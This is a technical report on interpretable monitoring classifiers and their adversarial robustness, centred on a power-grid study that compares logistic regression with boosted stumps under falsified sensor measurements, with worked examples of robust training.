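# Interpretable classifiers and adversarial robustness in safety-critical monitoring

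## What a monitoring classifier does and what is asked of it

A monitoring classifier is a program that takes measurements from a running system and continuously labels them as normal or alarm, or as one of several named events. In the control room of an electricity grid, the measurements are voltages, currents and frequencies, and the event might be a short circuit, planned maintenance on a line or a false command from an intruder. A classifier for network security uses traffic records, and one for a hospital uses vital signs and laboratory values. A human operator receives the output and has seconds or minutes to decide whether to believe it and what to do.

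Engineers train the classifier on past records whose correct category they know, then rely on it to classify new readings. A missed event can wreck equipment or harm a patient, and a long run of false alarms leads operators to ignore a real one.

Many operators prefer an interpretable classifier, a model whose complete decision rule a person can read and follow, such as a small logistic regression, a short rule list or a small tree. If an alarm depends mostly on one temperature probe, the operator can see that and check the probe, though whether people under time pressure use a model this way has to be tested by experiment. The alternative is an opaque model, which is too complicated for anyone to follow and usually comes with a post-hoc explanation, an approximate account of one decision computed afterwards. SHAP and LIME are the common methods for computing these explanations. Writers on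 interpretability often call the opaque model a "black box", but security researchers use that phrase for a kind of attacker.

### Reading a small model

Logistic regression multiplies each reading by a fixed number, its weight, adds up the products together with a constant, and converts the total into a probability:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here the x's are the readings, the w's are the weights, b is the constant (the intercept) and z is the score. A score of zero gives a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as the score rises and 0 as it falls.

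Take an invented monitor for a failing pump bearing. It has three readings, each expressed in standard deviations from its usual value:

z = −3 + 2 × vibration + 1 × temperature − 0.5 × pressure

When all three readings are at their usual values, the score is −3 and the probability of a failing bearing is about 5%. One standard deviation of extra vibration adds 2 to the score, which multiplies the odds of failure by e², or about 7.4. One standard deviation of extra temperature adds 1, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Pressure has a negative weight, so a low reading raises the score. If vibration and temperature are each one standard deviation high and pressure is one standard deviation low, the score is −3 + 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 0.5. The probability of failure is then 62%, and a monitor with its threshold at 50% raises the alarm. An operator could redo this sum on paper and see that vibration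 contributed most.

Some readable models use only whole-number points. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) reproduces one for the risk that a released prisoner is arrested again within three years. Three items about prior arrests and one for release between the ages of 18 and 24 add a point each, and release at 40 or older subtracts one. A total of 1 corresponds to a risk of 50%, 2 to 73.1% and 4 to 95.3%, which match the logistic formula with an intercept of −1. An optimisation algorithm chose the items and points from data, although the card looks like a rule of thumb.

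A boosted-tree model adds together the outputs of many small decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no tests on the readings. Training fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. Common implementations include XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost. When a model has hundreds of trees, nobody can follow the sum by eye.

The smallest decision tree is a decision stump, which makes a single split on one feature, such as whether vibration is above 1.5. A model made only of boosted stumps is additive, meaning its score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. An engineer can plot each function as a curve. Logistic regression is also additive, and each of its functions is a straight line.

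### Accuracy with and without an attacker

Clean accuracy is the share of cases that a model classifies correctly when nobody has tampered with the inputs. It depends on where the operator sets the alarm threshold, so researchers often also report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that the classifier ranks every positive case below every negative one.

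In an evasion attack, someone changes the inputs to a trained classifier, without changing the classifier itself, so that it gives the wrong answer. In the pump example, an intruder on the sensor network could report vibration 0.3 lower than it is and pressure 0.4 higher. The score then drops by 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8, from 0.5 to −0.3. The probability falls to 43%, so no alarm sounds even though the bearing is still failing.

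Any statement about resistance to such attacks must specify a perturbation budget, the largest input change that the analyst assumes the attacker can make. The budget is usually written ε, and its meaning depends on the norm, the rule for measuring the size of a change across several readings. Four norms are in common use, although one of them, ℓ0, is strictly a count rather than a norm.

| Norm | What it measures | Size of the pump attack | An attacker it fits |
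|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | Number of readings changed | 2 | Has taken over a few sensors and can report any value from them |
| ℓ1 | Sum of the absolute changes | 0.7 | Can spread changes over any sensors, but only up to a fixed total |
| ℓ2 | Square root of the summed squares | 0.5 | Must pass a consistency check that adds up squared deviations |
| ℓ∞ | Largest single change | 0.4 | Can bias every sensor, but only within its normal measurement error |

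An ℓ0 budget naturally describes a sparse attack, which changes a few inputs a lot, while an ℓ∞ budget describes a dense attack, which changes many inputs a little.

Robust accuracy is the share of cases still correct under the worst change within the budget. Suppose a monitor labels 950 of 1,000 recorded events correctly, but some permitted change would flip the label for 350 of those 950. Its clean accuracy is 95% and its robust accuracy is 60%. Robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because making no change is always within the budget. It is also harder to measure, because a failed attack does not rule out a better one. Testing with attacks therefore gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Certification proves that no change within the budget can alter a given decision, so the share of cases that are both correct and certified gives a lower bound.

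The attacker's knowledge also matters. A white-box attacker knows the model fully, like a former engineer who kept a copy of the pump monitor's weights. A gray-box attacker knows only part of the system or its data, like a contractor who has last year's sensor logs but not the weights. A black-box attacker can only query the model by feeding in readings and watching whether the alarm trips. Attackers without the weights can still train a stand-in model and build an attack against it. An attack that then succeeds against the real monitor is said to transfer.

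Interpretability alone does not imply any of these levels. Disclosure means giving a model's parameters or explanations to people outside the organisation that runs it, and a utility can use an interpretable model without disclosing either.

### Readable, accurate and hard to fool

Discussions of trustworthy monitoring often fail to distinguish three properties: whether the operator can read the model, whether it is accurate on ordinary data, and whether it is hard to fool. The pump monitor is as readable as a model can be, yet two modest falsifications prevent it from raising an alarm. This shows that a readable model is not necessarily hard to fool. It does not show that readable models are generally easier to fool, since an opaque model might have failed on the same readings.

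Some researchers expect interpretability and robustness to go together. Pan and Zhang (2021), in *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models*, trained image-recognition networks layer by layer, keeping only the features that a person recognised as meaningful, and reported that the resulting networks withstood adversarial attacks better. They call a deep network interpretable when its intermediate features match human concepts. Logistic regression on sensor readings has no intermediate features, so the result is weak evidence about the kind of monitor an operator would read.

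Others argue that hiding a model prevents people from gaming it. Rudin doubted this, arguing that a system open to gaming is probably badly designed, and that in a good one people improve their scores by improving what it measures, as when a borrower becomes more creditworthy. This is a fair answer for borrowers, but it doesn't cover evasion attacks on sensors, where the attacker changes only the sensor's reading and not the condition of the bearing.

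### Must a readable model be less accurate?

Most of the argument over interpretable models has concerned clean accuracy. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for them in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019. She objected to deploying an opaque model for high-stakes decisions and explaining it afterwards. She argued that a post-hoc explanation cannot be wholly faithful, because one that matched the model everywhere would be equivalent to it and make the original unnecessary. If an explanation agrees with the model on 90% of inputs, it is wrong about the model's behavior on the other 10%.

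Later measurements give this some support. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, tried to reconstruct models' outputs from explanations alone by adding up the effect attributed to each feature. SHAP recovered about 80% of the variance in the outputs and LIME 54%. Part of the loss comes from interactions between features, which such a sum cannot capture.

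Rudin's second claim was that opaque models are usually unnecessary. She wrote that when data are structured and the features meaningful, logistic regression or a decision list often performs about as well as boosted trees or a neural network. In her work on predicting electrical grid failures in New York City, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. By reading the models, her team found errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose, and correcting these brought significant gains. She also pointed to COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk of reoffending that draws on more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules using age, sex and prior offences had similar error rates.

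She offered a technical reason why this might happen often. Finite data usually leave many models that perform nearly as well as the best one, and together these form the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) limits this argument to noisy outcomes, where identical inputs can lead to different results. For tasks such as image recognition, where the input determines the label, she accepts that complicated networks have a large advantage. Monitoring probably includes both kinds of task. A short circuit leaves a definite trace in voltage and current, whereas the same vital signs can precede a recovery or a collapse, so her argument should be stronger for monitoring patients.

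The opposing view is older. The statistician Leo Breiman wrote in 2001 that "Accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods." *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) recounts physicists saying much the same about neural networks at the Large Hadron Collider. Rudin replied that Breiman had compared complex models only with plain linear ones and with trees from a 1984 algorithm that did not optimise overall accuracy. But she conceded that linear models are often too simple, because a linear score must rise or fall steadily with age when the true risk may level off. Among readable models, she prefers additive ones with curves, optimised small trees and optimised scorecards. Logistic regression had matched every other method on the New York data, but she does not expect it to do so in general.

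Selbæk and Hammer found a mean AUC of 0.917 for four opaque models, 0.900 for an additive model with curves and 0.883 for a linear one. About half the linear model's shortfall therefore came from its straight lines and half from its lack of interactions. Advocates of either interpretable or opaque models could cite these figures, because the full difference in AUC is only 0.034 but reduces the share of wrongly ordered pairs by more than a quarter, from 11.7% to 8.3%.

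Rankings make linear models look worse. *TabArena* (2025), a running benchmark for tabular data, gives tuned and ensembled linear models an Elo rating (the system used for chess players) of 919, against 1,446 for XGBoost. On the usual Elo scale, that lead means winning about 19 in 20 comparisons. But Elo counts wins and ignores margins, so a small but steady advantage produces a large lead. In a medical setting, *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) reports on a kidney-allocation system that settled 93.5% of cases with interpretable rules and had an average decision cost 9.1% higher than XGBoost's.

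Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest recent test of readable models in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*. They used 216 real datasets from the Penn Machine Learning Benchmark, 137 for regression (predicting a quantity) and 79 for classification into two classes. They tested nine methods for regression and seven for classification, so their total of sixteen counts some methods twice. They tuned each method separately on each dataset and limited ordinary decision trees to six levels to keep them readable.

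In regression, the methods ranked clearly, with Explainable Boosting Machines, which are additive models built by boosting, first and linear models near the bottom. In classification, the task of a monitor, Explainable Boosting Machines kept a slight lead and Naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic method, did badly. Logistic regression, two kinds of tree, nearest neighbours and an additive neural network fell between them and overlapped too much for a stable ranking. The researchers could not predict from a dataset's characteristics which method would perform best. However, logistic regression ranked higher where a single feature separated the classes well, so it may suit monitors with one highly informative sensor.

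For a control room, this suggests that logistic regression performs nearly as well as most other readable classifiers, and that anyone choosing among them should test several on local data. Billa and colleagues included no opaque model, so their results cannot settle the dispute between Rudin and Breiman's followers. The method that searches for the smallest accurate tree took about a hundred times as long to train as an ordinary tree method.

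Billa and colleagues also tested robustness, by which they mean performance when the proportion of positives changes by up to a factor of two between training and use. No attacker chose those changes to cause errors, and the accuracy figures from the other comparisons also describe performance without an attacker. A utility can use those figures to estimate how much accuracy it would lose in ordinary operation by choosing a readable monitor. To learn whether that choice makes the monitor less robust to falsified readings, it needs experiments that include an attacker, such as a power-grid test that compared logistic regression with boosted stumps.

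## A power-grid test of logistic regression against boosted stumps

An electricity grid can lose a large generator or a large consumer without warning, and its operators need to know within seconds which has happened. When a generator drops out, demand exceeds supply and the grid's frequency falls. When a large load disconnects, the frequency rises and operators need to respond in the opposite way. Bahwal, Kosut and Sankar (2024), in *An Adversarial Approach to Evaluating the Robustness of Event Identification Models*, trained logistic regression and boosted stumps to tell these events apart, then attacked both models with falsified measurements. They concluded that a simpler model such as logistic regression is more susceptible to attack than boosting. If that held in general, an operator who chose the simplest readable model would get a less robust one.

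### From grid signals to features

Both models use data from phasor measurement units (PMUs), which measure voltage and current at one point of the grid, here 30 times a second. PMUs synchronise their readings to a common clock, so engineers can compare distant places at the same instant. A phasor describes an alternating voltage or current by its magnitude and its angle, which is how far the wave is through its cycle. Bahwal and colleagues used three channels from every PMU: voltage magnitude, voltage angle and frequency.

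After a disturbance, these signals oscillate for a while before they settle. Engineers can approximate the oscillation as a sum of a few fading waves, called modes:

x(t) ≈ A₁e^(−d₁t) cos(2πf₁t + θ₁) + A₂e^(−d₂t) cos(2πf₂t + θ₂) + …

The frequency of a mode is f, and its damping, d, sets how quickly it dies away. For instance, a mode with f = 0.5 and d = 0.35 completes one swing every two seconds and loses half its size in that time. A and θ are the strength and timing of the mode at a particular PMU, which engineers call the magnitude and angle of the residue. Within one channel, all PMUs on the grid share the same f and d, but each has its own residues.

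The extraction method comes from an earlier paper by the same group, *A Machine Learning Framework for Event Identification via Modal Analysis* (Taghipourbazargani, Dasarathy and colleagues, 2022). They subtracted the straight-line trend from each signal, arranged the samples in a large matrix, discarded its weakest components as noise, and calculated the modes from what remained. Six modes, in three mirror-image pairs, reproduced their simulated signals with an average error below 1%, so they kept one mode from each pair. They kept residues only from the 20 PMUs where the oscillation was strongest. With three channels, this gave 378 numbers for each event. Extracting the features and classifying an event took about 1.1 seconds on an ordinary computer.

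These features have a physical meaning, which makes the model easier to read, but a logistic regression with 378 weights is still too long to follow. Taghipourbazargani and colleagues got their best results from only 10 or 11 features, few enough for an engineer to inspect. However, they ordered the PMUs by the strength of their residues in each event, so "the largest residue in the first mode" can come from a different PMU each time. An operator could see that this feature drove the decision but would need another step to identify the PMU. Bahwal and colleagues describe both of their models as interpretable without reporting how many features either one used.

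The earlier paper's results are also a reason for caution about comparisons on simulated data. The task was to distinguish generation losses from line trips, in which a transmission line disconnects. A support vector machine, a more flexible classifier that can draw curved boundaries between classes, slightly outperformed logistic regression on 800 simulated events, but logistic regression did slightly better on 70 real events from a large American utility. Taghipourbazargani and colleagues thought the support vector machine had probably overfitted the small real dataset.

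### The simulated grid and the two models

Bahwal and colleagues used only simulated events. Their grid was a synthetic model of South Carolina with 90 generators, 466 branches, 206 loads and 500 buses, the junctions where lines, generators and loads meet. They placed 95 PMUs at the buses with the most generation or demand. For each event, they ran the grid in steady state for one second, triggered the event and recorded the next ten seconds.

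To produce generation losses, the researchers disconnected each of the 50 largest generators under 15 loading conditions. To produce load losses, they disconnected each of the 75 largest loads under 10 conditions. Each set gave 750 events, for a total of 1,500. Overall demand varied only between 90% and 100% of its full value, so the data contain no lightly loaded nights. The data also contain no combinations of faults.

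They set aside 20% of the events for testing and trained each model on a separate 40%, or about 600 events. The boosted model consisted entirely of decision stumps, each with two possible outputs. On untampered test events, the boosted model had an AUC close to 1. Logistic regression also did well but scored lower.

### What the attacker knows and can change

The white-box attacker in this study knows the feature extraction, the model's type and all its parameters. The gray-box attacker knows the feature extraction and has historical data from the same grid, but does not know the operator's model, so trains a stand-in. Both attackers see every measurement and know which event has occurred, but they can falsify measurements from only some of the PMUs. Bahwal and colleagues left out a black-box attacker, who would not know the feature extraction either, because they would have had to build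 a separate identification system for that attacker to use.

Bahwal and colleagues varied the number of falsified PMUs from 1 to 20. This number works like an ℓ0 budget on PMUs rather than on single readings, since an attacker who controls a PMU controls all three of its channels. They also limited the feature values the attacker could target. A mode's frequency could rise to at most twice its true value, its damping had to stay above zero, and the magnitude of a residue had to stay between 80% and 200% of its true value, but they did not restrict the angles.

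These limits are loose and do not set a single budget ε. The attacker could also amplify the falsified signals until those PMUs ranked among the 20 whose residues the classifier uses, and Bahwal and colleagues state no limit on that amplification. Their results therefore cannot be converted into robust accuracy at a given ε, or compared directly with results from studies that use such a budget.

The simulated attacker also had the advantage of working with the complete recording of each event. In a live attack, the readings arrive as a stream, so an intruder would have to falsify the first samples before the last ones existed. The experiment is best read as a test of what the classifiers can withstand in an unfavourable case, and does not estimate how often real intruders would succeed.

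### Results

For each number of falsified PMUs, Bahwal and colleagues averaged the AUC over ten random choices of which PMUs the attacker controlled. They plotted the results as curves and described them in words.

| Model under attack | White box: attacker plans against this model | Gray box: attacker plans against the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | AUC close to 0 with 2 or 3 PMUs | Larger loss, which fluctuates as the number of PMUs grows |
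| Boosted stumps | AUC close to 0 with 2 or 3 PMUs | Smaller loss |

An AUC near 0 is much worse than guessing. It means the classifier rated nearly every generation loss as less likely to be a generation loss than the load losses were. Two or three PMUs are a small share of the grid's 95, but they are 10 to 15% of the 20 that supply residues. The shared modes may also help the attacker, because a false signal from one PMU can distort the frequency and damping that the method estimates for the whole grid.

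The attack succeeded against the classifier, but it might not deceive control-room operators. With three PMUs falsified, the other 92 still send genuine readings, and an operator who checked the frequency on those would probably see whether it had fallen or risen. The experiment did not include an operator or any automatic check of this kind.

In the gray-box setting, both models lost accuracy, but less than against an attacker with full knowledge. Bahwal and colleagues call the loss "significant" in their results and "relatively modest" in their conclusion, and without published values it is hard to tell which description is more accurate. Boosting kept more of its AUC. Giving the attacker more PMUs sometimes did less damage to logistic regression. Bahwal and colleagues think this is because the attacker had planned against the boosted model, so the additional changes could push the logistic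 score in the wrong direction for the attacker.

### Is the simpler model more susceptible?

The white-box results give little support to the claim about simpler models, since both classifiers collapsed after the attacker had taken over two or three PMUs. The claim rests on the gray-box comparison, where the two models faced different attacks. The attacker used boosted stumps as the stand-in for logistic regression, and logistic regression as the stand-in for boosted stumps. Any difference in the outcome could come from the model under attack or from the stand-in. A fairer test would attack both models through the same third model, or add a case where the attacker guesses the right model type and trains a second logistic regression on the historical data.

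The size of the falsification may also differ, because the attacker stops changing the planned features once the stand-in gives the wrong answer. Suppose a stump tests whether a reading is above 1.5 and the true reading is 1.8. If lowering it to 1.6 is enough to fool the logistic regression, an attacker who plans against that model will stop there, and the stump's output will not change. An attacker who plans against the stump has to lower the reading to 1.5, which moves the linear score further than was needed to fool the logistic regression. Logistic regression would then look weaker partly because it had faced the larger change. With a true reading of 1.51, the advantage could be reversed, since a tiny change would flip the stump's output but barely move the linear score. Bahwal and colleagues do not report how large each attack's changes were, so readers cannot tell how much this mattered.

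The attacker must also choose which way to push each feature. For logistic regression, the weights give the direction exactly. A stump has no useful slope, because its output is flat on either side of the threshold. Bahwal and colleagues instead used the difference between the stump's two outputs, which they call a "crude approximation" of the gradient. This approximation ignores how far the reading is from the threshold, so a stump that the attacker could flip easily counts as much as one that the attacker cannot flip.

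The crude approximation is not a reason to reverse the ranking. In the white-box setting, it can't have made boosting look much stronger than it is, since the attack brought boosting's AUC close to zero anyway. In the gray-box setting, it was used against logistic regression, and a more precise attack might have harmed that model more. But the approximation does make the fluctuating curve hard to interpret, because the fluctuations may reflect a poorly aimed attack more than any property of logistic regression.

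The experiment's design and reporting also limit the conclusion. Bahwal and colleagues trained both models only on untampered data, so neither was defended, and hardening both could change their ranking. They report only the average over the ten choices of PMUs, which hides how much the results depend on the attacker's position, and they don't report repeating the experiment with different training data. Boosting also had the higher AUC before the attack, which may account for some of its lead under attack.

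Bahwal and colleagues may have overestimated the performance of both models because of how they divided the data. Each generator appears in 15 simulations that differ only in loading. They report balancing the two types of event across the sets, but don't report keeping all the simulations of a generator in the same set. If the training data included near-copies of test events, the test was easier than one using generators whose failures were not in the training data.

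Work on a different grid problem suggests that this kind of overlap can matter a good deal. Hoque, Sharif and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids*, classified half-second windows of network traffic and electrical measurements as normal operation or one of five attacks. When they shuffled the windows before dividing them, their detector had a macro-F1 of 0.96. (Macro-F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into a score for each class, then averages those scores.) When they trained on earlier windows and tested on later ones, it fell to 0.88. Shuffling raised the scores of every family of models they tried, and by more than the non-linear families differed from one another in the chronological test. A model's modest lead on a simple split is therefore weak evidence that it would do better than the others in use.

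Bahwal and colleagues also do not report whether the falsified signals would have passed the checks that control rooms already make. Operators commonly compare measurements with a physical model of the grid and flag those that do not fit, so a crude falsification might be caught before it misled anyone. But Hoque and colleagues showed in simulation that an attacker who knows the grid's layout can choose false values that agree with one another, and that checking a single snapshot against the physical model does not detect them.

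On one simulated grid, undefended boosted stumps kept more of their AUC than undefended logistic regression when each faced an attack planned against the other. This is a reason to test boosted stumps when an attacker is unlikely to learn the model, but it does not show that simplicity caused the difference.

### Two readable models

Both models in the study are readable. Boosting usually produces an opaque model because it combines larger trees that each test several features. Here every tree was a stump, which tests a single feature, so the score is additive and an engineer can plot it as one step-shaped curve for each feature. Bahwal and colleagues wrote that they chose the two models because "they are interpretable, fairly simple" and differ in complexity.

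The test therefore compares two kinds of additive model, one built from straight lines and the other from steps. If boosting's advantage is real, an operator could have it without giving up readability, provided the model uses few enough features. The steps also make it possible to calculate exactly how much change a boosted-stump model can withstand.

Evidence about opaque models has to come from other experiments. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Network-Based Power System Event Classification Models*, Cheng, Yamashita and Yu (2022) added tailored noise to PMU signals and found that leading deep-learning classifiers of grid events were extremely vulnerable. Hoque and colleagues built their detector as a random forest, which combines the votes of many trees, and explained it with SHAP. They call it interpretable, but in this report's terms it is an opaque model with post-hoc explanations.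 Attacks adapted to the detector lowered its macro-F1 to 0.67, and a stronger joint attack lowered it to 0.34, although Hoque and colleagues consider the changes behind both figures infeasible on a real grid.

These experiments used different data, events and limits on the attacker, so their figures cannot be used to rank opaque models against readable ones. But the results make it implausible that a utility could protect its event classifier simply by replacing logistic regression with an opaque model.

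### Defending the classifiers

The group has since worked on defences. Bahwal's (2026) doctoral dissertation at Arizona State University, *Machine Learning Algorithms for Secure and Reliable Electric Grid Operations and Control*, repeats that simpler models such as logistic regression are "generally more vulnerable" than boosting. That judgement comes from the part of the dissertation that covers the same two events and the same white-box and gray-box attacks, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

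Bahwal then tried two defences against white-box attacks on the simulated South Carolina grid. One was adversarial retraining, which means repeatedly attacking the model and retraining it with the attacked events included. It helped only modestly. Similarly, Hoque and colleagues recovered part of their random forest's lost performance with adversarial training and a method based on adding random noise.

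Bahwal's other defence kept the event classifier and added a second classifier to detect falsified measurements. With both in use, fewer than 0.1% of attacks succeeded undetected. This gain is far larger than any shown from replacing logistic regression with boosted stumps, and it suggests that a utility could keep the model its operators prefer and focus on detecting tampering. Before relying on the figure, the utility would need to know how often the detector rejects genuine events, and whether it still works against an attacker who knows about it and tries to deceive both classifiers at once.

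## Why a linear score can be shifted, and how far

The power-grid test could not show the largest falsification that logistic regression withstands, because the attacker had no single budget. For a linear model, anyone with the weights can calculate that size exactly. The calculation also helps to show which weaknesses come from the linear form and which any classifier would have on the same data.

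### The smallest change that flips a decision

Suppose an attacker adds δ₁ to the first reading, δ₂ to the second, and so on. Because the score is a weighted sum, it moves by

w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ

whatever the true readings are. The attacker tries to make this sum as large as possible in the harmful direction while keeping the change within the budget ε. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, use the standard name for the largest sum that a change of size 1 can produce: the dual norm of the weights, written ‖w‖*. An attacker with budget ε can therefore move the score by at most ε‖w‖*, and the smallest change that brings the score to zero has size

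|z| / ‖w‖*

The dual norm depends on which norm defines the attacker's budget. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker can move every reading by the full ε, so the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, ‖w‖₁. Under an ℓ1 budget, the attacker does best to change only the reading with the largest absolute weight, and the dual norm is that absolute weight. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, and the best ℓ2 attack changes each reading in proportion to its weight.

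The pump monitor has an intercept of −3 and weights of 2 for vibration, 1 for temperature and −0.5 for pressure. Suppose vibration is 1.5 standard deviations above its usual value, temperature is 1.0 above and pressure is 0.8 below. The score is −3 + 3 + 1 + 0.4 = 1.4, which gives a probability of 80%, and the alarm sounds.

| Budget | Dual norm of the weights | Smallest change that silences the alarm | How the attacker spends it |
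|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 2 + 1 + 0.5 = 3.5 | 1.4 / 3.5 = 0.40 | Lowers vibration and temperature by 0.40 each, raises pressure by 0.40 |
| ℓ2 | √(4 + 1 + 0.25) = 2.29 | 1.4 / 2.29 = 0.61 | Lowers vibration by 0.53 and temperature by 0.27, raises pressure by 0.13 |
| ℓ1 | 2 | 1.4 / 2 = 0.70 | Lowers vibration by 0.70 |

With a smaller budget of ε = 0.3 in ℓ∞, the attacker can lower the score by at most 0.3 × 3.5 = 1.05, which leaves 0.35. The probability falls from 80% to 59%, still above the 50% threshold. This calculation is therefore a certificate that no ℓ∞ change of 0.3 or less can prevent this alarm.

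An ℓ0 budget offers no such guarantee, because it does not limit the size of each change. Lowering vibration by 0.7, lowering temperature by 1.4, or raising pressure by 2.8 would each silence the alarm alone. To protect against an attacker who controls one sensor, the monitor must limit the values it accepts.

A model can become more confident without becoming more robust. If an engineer doubled all the weights and the intercept, the score would rise to 2.8 and the probability to 94%. The dual norm would double too, so the same change of 0.40 would still silence the alarm. Lowering the alarm threshold does make the alarm harder to silence. If the alarm sounds at a probability of 20%, the attacker has to push the score down to −1.39, which takes an ℓ∞ change of 0.80. However, the lower threshold also causes more false alarms in ordinary operation and lets an attacker trigger a false alarm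 with a smaller change.

### Why many small changes add up

A linear model with many features can have a large sum of absolute weights even if each weight is small. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows that if n weights have an average absolute value of m, an attacker who changes every reading by ε in the harmful direction shifts the score by ε × m × n. For a given m, the shift grows in proportion to the number of readings, even though no single reading changes by more than ε.

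Suppose a model gives each of the grid study's 378 features a weight of 0.1. An attacker who lowers every feature by 0.1 lowers the score by 3.78, enough to reduce a probability of 95% to 30%. Random measurement errors of the same size would typically shift the score by only about 0.19, because most of them cancel out.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved that the random noise a linear classifier tolerates, measured in the ℓ2 norm, exceeds the smallest harmful change by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of inputs. An engineer who tests a linear monitor with many inputs by adding random noise will therefore greatly overestimate its resistance to an attacker.

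Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated the effect on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. Their logistic regression misclassified 1.6% of unaltered 3s and 7s. When they changed every pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction set by the sign of its weight, the error rate rose to 99%, although people can still read such images. This is the worst possible change of that size for logistic regression, but only an approximation to the worst for a neural network. Even so, a change of the same size made one network misclassify 89.4% of digits.

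Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they also behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* disputed this in 2019. It found that a network's output passes through many separate linear pieces between an image and its attacked version, whereas the linear explanation assumes only one. That explanation is exact for logistic regression but doubtful as a full account of deep networks.

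A linear model with many features becomes fragile when each feature carries only weak evidence. Averaging the features cancels their random errors, so the model can be very accurate, but it does not cancel a bias that an attacker adds to all of them. If every feature carries equally strong evidence, adding more features does not make the model more fragile, because the untampered score grows as fast as the attacker's shift and the flip distance stays the same.

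### Exact robust accuracy and robust training

If y is +1 for an alarm and −1 for normal operation, then y × z is positive whenever the model is right. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, give the condition under which a linear model stays right for every change within an ℓ∞ budget:

y × z > ε‖w‖₁

An engineer can therefore measure robust accuracy by calculating ε‖w‖₁ once and counting the test cases whose y × z exceeds it. For the pump monitor at ε = 0.3, this threshold is 1.05. Suppose ten test events have y × z values of 3.1, 2.6, 2.2, 1.9, 1.4, 1.2, 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.5. Nine are positive, so clean accuracy is 90%. Six exceed 1.05, so robust accuracy is 60%. At ε = 0.1, the threshold drops to 0.35 and robust accuracy is 80%.

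For a linear model, the upper bound on robust accuracy from attacks therefore equals the lower bound from certification, and one pass through the test data is enough to draw the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε. This advantage makes linear models easier to assess, but it does not make them more robust.

The formula applies to changes in the features that enter the score. In the grid test, the attacker falsified raw signals, which a nonlinear procedure then turned into features, so a budget on the signals would not translate into a simple budget on the features. The formula also assumes that the attacker can change every reading independently. If physical limits or plausibility checks rule out some changes, true robust accuracy may be higher than the formula gives.

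Training can use the same idea. Logistic regression normally learns its weights by minimising the average of a loss, log(1 + e^(−yz)), which is small when the model gives the true class a high probability. To train against an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget, the engineer puts the worst-case score into the loss:

log(1 + e^(ε‖w‖₁ − yz))

Goodfellow and colleagues derived this robust logistic loss, but the formula printed in their paper also multiplies ε‖w‖₁ by y, which would wrongly lower the loss for cases labelled −1. If the perturbation is bounded in another norm, that norm's dual replaces ‖w‖₁. Adversarial training of a neural network is slow because it requires a new search for attacks at every step. For logistic regression, the closed-form loss already accounts for the worst attack, so robust training takes little more computation than ordinary training.

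### Regularisation as a kind of robust training

Engineers often use regularisation, which adds a penalty on large weights during training, to stop a model from fitting noise. Xu and colleagues proved that, for support vector machines, this amounts to training against a particular attacker. In its basic form, a support vector machine is a linear classifier that minimises the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yz). The loss is zero when the model classifies a case correctly with a score of at least 1 in size, and it rises linearly as yz falls below 1.

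Their attacker can alter the training cases, but the sizes of all the changes together may not exceed a total c. If no straight boundary separates the training classes perfectly, then minimising the worst total hinge loss is the same problem as minimising

total hinge loss + c‖w‖*

This is because the separation condition rules out a perfect boundary, so at least one training case lies on the wrong side, where the loss rises by one unit for each unit the score worsens. The attacker can use the whole budget on that case and raise the total loss by c‖w‖*. Spreading the budget over several cases cannot raise the total further, because the loss never rises faster than this for any case.

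This supports a limited claim that regularised models are robust, because all the training cases share the budget. With 600 training events and c = 3, the attacker could move one event by 3 or every event by 0.005. An intruder who can falsify each new event by 0.3 is far stronger. Xu and colleagues chose the shared budget because they thought assuming the worst change to every case at once would make training too cautious. Their choice is reasonable for sensor noise but less so for an attacker who can tamper with every event.

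Adversarially trained logistic regression gives each case its own perturbation budget and applies its penalty inside the loss, so the penalty's effect depends on how well the model classifies each case. The figures below use the pump monitor's weights with ε = 0.3.

| y × z | Ordinary loss | Robust loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| 1.4 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 1.35 | 0.66 |
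| −3 | 3.05 | 4.07 | 1.02 |

An ordinary ℓ1 penalty with the same coefficient would add 1.05 to the average loss no matter how well the model fitted. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore regard it as harsher than adversarial training, whose penalty fades once the model is right by a wide margin. They also warn that the penalty may not fade if the model is too simple to fit its data, because few cases then reach a wide margin, and adversarial training makes the fit worse. Both methods limit the sum of absolute weights, which tends to concentrate weight on fewer features, but an engineer cannot treat the coefficient of an ordinary penalty as the ε that the model will withstand.

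### When a straight boundary costs robustness

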